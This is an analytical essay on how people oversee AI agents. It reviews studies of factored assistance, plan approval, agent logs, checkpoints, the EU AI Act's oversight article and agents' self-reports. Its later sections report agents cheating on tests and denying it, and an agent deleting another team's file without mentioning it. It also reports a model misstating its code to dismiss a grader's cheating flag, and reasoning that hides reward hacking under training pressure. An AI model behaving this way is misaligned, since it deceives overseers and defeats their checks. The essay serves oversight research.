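Unaided participants answered 28.4% of these questions correctly. Another group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and got 38.3% right, about the same as the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the extra correct answers came on the 46 questions that the model got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the questions it got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, not a significant change. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of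 the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

The other kind of help was closer to factored cognition. The model split each question into subtasks, about nine on average, and proposed an answer to each. A person had to answer any subtask where the model's confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers into a final one.

The table counts a question as correct if the majority answer was correct:

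| Type of question | Unaided people | Model alone | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual searches | 9 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Very hard expert questions | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Logic and other puzzles | 13 of 46 | 12 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Deception (three datasets) | 9 of 17 | 14 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
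| All | 43 of 122 | 46 of 122 | 36 of 122 |

Xu and colleagues report gains over unaided people of 10 points on factual searches, 25 on long stories and 18 on the very hard questions. These gains amount to eight questions in total. The gain on long stories is also weak evidence that people can check the work, because the model sent them only 0.5% of the subtasks for that dataset, and the result equalled the model's own score. Factual searches are the best evidence for the method, because the model sent people almost half of the subtasks, and each one was typically a fact that a person could look up.

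With the method, the number of correct answers on deception fell from nine out of 17 to none. Even with so few questions, that drop is hard to attribute to chance. One passage in the paper gives the change as zero points, but the detailed results show that accuracy itself was zero.

The participants had to decide whether an AI assistant's behaviour in a transcript was suspicious. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split the topic of the conversation into subtasks, instead of splitting that question. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and the model produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and how to keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It answered all 14 itself with high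 confidence, and nobody was asked whether the agent's behaviour was suspicious.

A score of zero on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing. About a third of the transcripts in the full deception datasets were innocent, so a system that always answered "not suspicious" would normally get some right. The final step may often have returned no verdict on suspicion, which would fit the researchers' explanation.

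The model's confidence did not reliably show where it needed help. On the deception datasets, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On some science questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask and still reached a wrong final answer. On some logic puzzles, it translated each clue into symbols but left out the subtask of solving the puzzle.

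Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's behaviour, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They tested only one model and one way of dividing questions. Only 59 people worked on the subtasks, and none were recruited for expertise in the subject.

The design also left the last step to the model, which is nearly the reverse of the process-oriented support that Zhang and Reicherts recommend, in which AI helps people reach the answer themselves. In the paper's analysis, participants worked without the model's answers, but in its description of the interface, a proposed answer appeared beside each subtask. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for hiding an AI's conclusions than the analysis suggests. It shows more clearly the risk of letting an AI divide up the work. If an agent splits the database job into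 counting rows, merging records and applying the rule, a manager can check every part without asking whether the database contains all the orders.

### Approving a plan

Many agents write a plan before they start, which gives people something short to check while mistakes are still easy to fix. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a payment. Three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both and some neither.

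Participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted the flawed ones only about 13% of the time, averaged over tasks and groups, which is about as often as they distrusted the sound ones. Their trust hardly depended on whether the plan was any good. The comparison isn't perfect, because the flawed plans were all for tasks that people considered riskier, but greater risk should have made people more suspicious.

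One flawed plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent then skipped one of the transactions. When people could edit the plan, 10% to 13% of runs of this task ended correctly, compared with none when they couldn't. But people also edited the three sound plans, and the average quality of those plans fell from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. In the radiotherapy and concept experiments, too, people who could correct outputs made some good ones worse.

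Checking individual actions helped more in one task, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the user's request. When people could intervene during execution, 22% to 23% of the runs ended correctly, compared with 3% to 6% otherwise. More than three-quarters of the runs still ended wrongly, even though an itinerary is easy to compare with a request. Across all six tasks, no form of involvement significantly changed how often the agent got the right result, and being involved in both planning and execution made the work more demanding.

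### Reading the log

An agent's log records its actions, usually with screenshots and short explanations. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such logs, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser or approve risky actions.

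In one task, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for children and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to find the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price.

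The second study tested three summaries of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions, a text summary linked its claims to screenshots, and a "specification" listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, so the differences may reflect the tasks. Participants also took longest with the specification, at about nine minutes per wrong answer, including time spent thinking aloud.

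Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can search the right website in the right order and still read the wrong price. But participants also struggled when a summary left out the process, so removing the process isn't a simple fix.

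For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the requirements and assumptions to the log, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. They compared this version with the ordinary log on eight runs, half of which had ended in a wrong answer. HANSEL, built by Zhang and colleagues, instead picks out the web pages that the agent relied on and opens them as working pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place. A user who sees that the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit can change the location and get the right list. Fourteen people used HANSEL on eight tasks, and half of the answers were wrong.

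The published figures imply these results:

| What people saw | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected or spoiled | Average confidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI's ordinary log | 13 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4.17 |
| The log with requirements and assumptions | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 4.60 |
| A log with links to sources | 17 of 28 | 3 of 28 | 4.82 |
| The log with HANSEL's evidence pages | 19 of 28 | 1 of 28 | 6.05 |

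The two pairs aren't comparable, since HANSEL's users had to supply the right answer and not just reject the wrong one. Within each pair, the better display raised the catch rate little, if at all. The slight rise in accuracy with Magentic-UI came entirely from fewer false alarms, and the two extra errors caught with HANSEL could easily be due to chance.

Both displays seem to have saved time. People took 130 seconds on average to reach a correct answer with HANSEL and 168 without it. Participants who caught an error in Magentic-UI's work took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log, although this difference is uncertain. If people catch as many errors in less time, the display is an improvement, especially for someone with many runs to review.

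More worryingly, participants who missed an error in Magentic-UI's work were more confident in their answer with the new display (4.82 on average) than with the ordinary log (3.64). A manager who is wrongly confident is probably less likely than an unsure one to ask a colleague before closing an account. The green ticks beside the requirements may have raised confidence, because the researchers ticked every requirement that the agent's log recorded as met, even if it wasn't.

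A list of assumptions comes closest to revealing the missing phone orders. If the agent wrote "assumes this database contains every order", the manager could object. But the agent would have to recognise that it was making the assumption. One participant in the third study made a similar point about whether the agent's search was complete: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

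HANSEL can reveal that an answer has no supporting evidence without any help from the agent. In one run, the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar near a museum from memory, without consulting a page that supported its answer. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, which should make a user suspicious. It is less dependable when only part of the evidence is missing, because it missed about 14% of the relevant pages in tests.

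These catch rates of 54% to 68% are probably higher than people would achieve in everyday use. Participants knew their job was to check, half of the answers were wrong, and they could look things up on the web. Some redid the task themselves, which is practical for looking up the price of an aquarium ticket but not for a task that takes a day.

### Stopping the agent partway

People can check an agent's work at intervals instead of reviewing the whole log at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a formula for choosing when to check. It balances the time each check takes against the time an undetected error would waste.

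Checking early reduces the work an agent has to redo after a mistake. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in the second of eight steps, and each step takes 20 seconds. If the user finds the mistake at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user finds it at a checkpoint after the fourth step, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds.

The researchers tested the formula on 48 people supervising a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checkpoints reduced the average time per task from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred them to a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

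Zhou and colleagues measured time, not the share of errors that people caught. Six of the seven runs that each participant saw contained an error, whereas in ordinary use a person might approve dozens of correct checkpoints before a wrong one. That could make them less attentive, as rare errors did in several earlier experiments. People also don't want to check everything. In the researchers' preliminary interviews, one participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself".

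The formula also assumes the agent can redo anything it gets wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. In the database job, the obvious checkpoints are before the agent merges records, since merging may send emails, and before it closes any accounts. The manager could then check a few specific things before any damage was done.

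### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs of malfunction, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article also says that overseers should be able to remain aware of automation bias.

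Whether a system counts as "high-risk" depends mainly on what it is used for, not on whether it is an agent. The category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, as well as AI safety components in certain regulated products. The same agent would probably be high-risk when ranking job applicants but not when tidying a shop's customer database.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties would start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Companies therefore need to check the current text for the date that applies to their system.

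Article 14 doesn't specify which intermediate results a system must display or what share of errors people must catch. A company could offer a complete log, a stop button and a warning about automation bias as its means of oversight. Whether that makes oversight "effective" is debatable, since people with Magentic-UI's complete log still missed 11 of 24 errors.

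## What if the agent produces the measurements used to oversee it?

Heart-scan software learns to trace the ventricle from outlines drawn by experts, and its developers can score how closely its tracings match those outlines. It then reports the same quantities for every patient. But when an agent ends a job with "600 duplicates merged, no problems found", people or grading software may have scored its reports during training on how good they looked, without comparing them with what the agent had done. The agent also chooses what to report, so it can leave out a failed step.

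The figures in an agent's report may also have had nothing to do with its decision. Other programs have this problem too. EchoNet-Dynamic can display an outline that didn't determine the ejection fraction, and concept models can use information that their displayed concepts don't show. But those programs produce the same kind of output every time, so researchers can test how the output relates to the answer and expect the result to hold for the next patient. They can't expect this as readily of an agent, because its report takes a new form with each task.

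### Four ways a report can mislead

| Problem | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A mathematical proof has a plus sign where it needs a minus | Checking that step |
| Selective reporting | An agent deletes another team's file and doesn't mention it | A record of everything the agent did |
| Reasoning that doesn't reflect the real cause | A model picks an answer because of a hint, then gives other reasons | Removing the hint and asking again |
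| False reporting | An agent misstates the numbers in its own code | Comparing the report with the code |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A manager who checked only the free space would have concluded that the job was done.

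A false report differs from an honest error in that the agent had the correct information. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, described tests of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with tempting shortcuts. The grading software marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account of its solutions made this look like a fault in the grader. When peralice looked more closely, the model had misstated the numbers in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, peralice was looking for cheating and the software had flagged it, yet the model's account almost led peralice to dismiss the warning.

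Asking the agent whether it cheated is a weak check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Users' complaints can't show how often agents make false reports. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the website Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 3,607 unverified incidents that users reported. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and only 87 as "metric spoofing", which roughly means faking a measurement. But people usually notice when a folder disappears, and they can't report a faked measurement that fooled them.

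### Does written reasoning show why a model chose its answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can use this text in two ways. The overseer can treat it as an argument and look for mistakes, which works even if the model reached its answer by another route, as with the path through Fok and Weld's maze. The overseer can also treat it as a record of why the model acted, which is useful only if the record is faithful. If an agent closes 40 accounts, the overseer might confirm from the argument that each closure fits company policy, but would need a faithful record to know whether the agent had applied the policy or had picked accounts at random and looked for justifications afterwards.

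Researchers test faithfulness by changing something that should affect the answer, then checking whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A" on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

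*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models mention hints placed in their questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so an overseer shouldn't take detail as a sign of faithfulness. Newer models have since replaced both of these and may mention hints at quite different rates.

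Hints may also make written reasoning look less useful than it is, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But if a model can't do a long calculation without writing out the steps, the text is part of what produces the answer, and leaving out a step would be more likely to spoil the result.

A model's reasoning is also less certain to be faithful if the model can easily control what it contains. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. This ability makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of innocent behaviour, though it doesn't show that the model uses it to conceal anything.

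### When a penalty reached the reasoning by accident

In October 2026, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task properly. The run was small and didn't contribute to any model that Google released, according to the passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

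| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

An overseer who counted the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by 61%, even though the signs of it in the solutions had grown by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen by only about 10%, from about 89 to 80, while the number left out would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46.

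Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that applied the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run, although the comparison covers only two runs. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which could have come from the rest of the training.

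OpenAI researchers had deliberately done something similar in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), penalising a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. Google cites its own accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. After the accident, the Google model's reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it was still worth reading.

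The same thing could happen to any intermediate output that people reward for looking right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 60 of every 100 errors in an agent's reports, and training penalises the agent for those 60. If training eliminates 54 of them and none of the other 40, then 46 errors remain and reviewers catch only 6. The agent now makes less than half as many errors, but 40 still get past the reviewers, and the catch rate has fallen from 60% to 13%.

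Training an agent on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and can leave the ones they miss, even if the agent isn't deceiving anyone. In a test with randomly planted errors, reviewers could therefore catch a far larger share than they would of the agent's own errors. A developer can avoid much of this problem by scoring an intermediate output against an independent value, as developers of heart-scan software do when they compare the software's outline with an expert's.

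### How often agents cheat in tests

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, publishes the share of test runs in which each model's agent cheated. According to Faisal, the test has 25 scenarios, and agents attempt each version of a scenario five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

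| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four models with public weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

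The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to be chance, but small differences could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The figures also count an agent as cheating if it took a forbidden shortcut, even if it openly told the user about it.

A cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same rate in Gray Swan's scenarios, but on a benchmark that peralice is helping to develop, Fable cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus in about 30%. In one scenario, Fable's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). If newer models behave better when they recognise a test, their published rates will be lower than their rates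 in ordinary work.

### Who computes the measurement, and who checks it?

The obvious remedy is to get some of the measurements from a source other than the agent. Designers can do this in several ways, each of which leaves different errors uncaught.

| Remedy | Who produces the evidence | Who checks it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's log | The software in which the agent works | A person or monitoring software | Events that the software doesn't record, or that nobody notices in a long log |
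| Recomputation | A separate program working from the raw data | The program, with people looking into mismatches | Faults in the raw data or in the definition of the quantity |
| Random audit | A person who goes back to the raw evidence | The same person | Errors outside the sample |
| Machine-checked proof | The agent | A proof checker, with people reading the statement | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

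A log from the environment is the best protection against selective reporting. If the storage system records every deletion, the 9,100 MB file appears in the log whether or not the agent mentions it. A log can also show that an agent obtained a correct answer improperly, which the answer alone can't reveal. NIST used software to search records of past test runs for "solution contamination", in which an agent uses information it wasn't supposed to have. People confirmed every case the software found, but it may have missed others, so the totals are a minimum.

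An agent shouldn't be able to edit the log, because 25 of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* involved both overreach and deception, which includes avoiding detection. Even a trustworthy log helps only if someone reads it well. People missed errors in Magentic-UI's log, for example.

Recomputation needs less attention from people. A short script can count the rows in a customer database before and after the agent's work, or read the numbers from code and compare them with the agent's description, which would have exposed Fable's false report immediately. The script costs almost nothing to run, so a company can apply it to every task, and it works just as well when errors become rare.

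However, the script has to work from the raw data. If it adds up figures that the agent supplied, it checks only the arithmetic. The company should also write the script itself or get it from someone other than the agent, because an agent that writes its own test can make the same mistake in both the work and the test. Recomputation works only for quantities with an exact definition, such as the number of accounts with no orders for 24 months, and not for judgments such as whether a customer's complaint was reasonable. Even then, if the phone orders are missing from the database, the script will reproduce the agent's wrong list.

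Random audits can cover questions of judgment, but they examine only some of the work and reveal little about rare problems. Suppose an auditor checks 50 tasks and catches every case of cheating in them. If the agent cheats in 4.1% of tasks, the auditor will still find nothing 12% of the time. If it cheats in 0.8%, the auditor will find nothing 67% of the time. A clean audit of 50 tasks therefore can't show that an agent never cheats, though it would make a rate like Grok's very unlikely.

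Audits during training can also affect how the agent behaves. Suppose an agent that has failed a task gets a reward of 0 for admitting it and 1 for a false claim of success, unless an audit exposes the claim, in which case it loses P. If d is the chance of exposure, a false claim has a lower expected reward than an honest admission only when

P > (1 − d) / d

If auditors check 5% of tasks and catch 60% of the false claims in them, d is 3% and P must exceed 32 times the reward for success. If they compare every claim in the sample with the raw evidence and catch every false one, d rises to 5% and P must exceed only 19 times the reward. Developers could also give half the reward for an honest report of failure. With d at 3%, this would lower the necessary penalty to about 16 times the full reward, and a real success would still earn the most.

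This calculation treats the chance of exposure, d, as fixed. If auditors judge a report mainly by how convincing it is, training can make false reports more convincing, and d will fall. Google's accident involved this mistake, because the penalty depended on the text. Audits that check reports against raw evidence are harder to defeat this way. After training, audits no longer change the agent, but people can still use them to judge how much to rely on it.

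### What a proof checker leaves to people

In mathematics, the agent can safely produce the evidence itself. It writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. Nobody has to trust the agent or know how it found the proof. A step with the wrong sign fails the check, however persuasive the agent's explanation is.

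On 6 October 2026, for example, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. Some results came with proof code that a computer can check, but people had to check the others by reading them. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI's notes warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

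OpenAI withdrew three of 722 math manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error. OpenAI also corrected 14 others in that time, according to *OpenAI retire 3 manuscrits de maths produits par IA* (2026), from the French site Actu Alt Plus. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, but that figure isn't an estimate of how many contained errors, because nobody can read 722 research papers in a day.

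It isn't clear whether the three withdrawn papers had proof code. A checker would have rejected the faulty step, so any code they had must have left that step out or proved something different from the text. Even if none of the three had code, that would be weak evidence that checking prevented errors elsewhere. If half of all the papers had no code, three papers picked at random would all lack it 12.5% of the time. If the three withdrawn papers shared a single sign error, they are closer to one case than three, and the chance is nearer 50%. The way the checker works is a better reason to trust the checked proofs.

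The checker doesn't test whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative, even though this is false for ordinary subtraction, which may be what the person writing the statement meant. A statement's conditions can also contradict one another, in which case nothing satisfies them and any conclusion can be proved from them.

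People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. They also need to confirm that the code adds no axioms of its own and contains no placeholders for missing steps, though Lean can list these automatically. For a famous problem in number theory, the statement may take a few lines and use definitions that mathematicians have relied on for years, while the proof runs to thousands of lines. Checking then takes much less effort than redoing the proof. In a newer field, the agent may have had to write the definitions too, and a subtle mistake in one could be as hard to find as a mistake in an ordinary proof.

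It helps if someone other than the agent writes the formal statement before the agent starts the proof. The agent then can't make its task easier by changing what it has to prove, and readers can test the definitions on simple cases whose answers they already know. Someone could also write exact statements for parts of the database job, such as "no merge deletes an unpaid invoice", and software could check that the agent's program satisfies them. But "close only the accounts of customers who have left" can't be stated exactly until the company decides what counts as leaving, and a program proved correct under the wrong definition would still close the accounts of people who order by phone.
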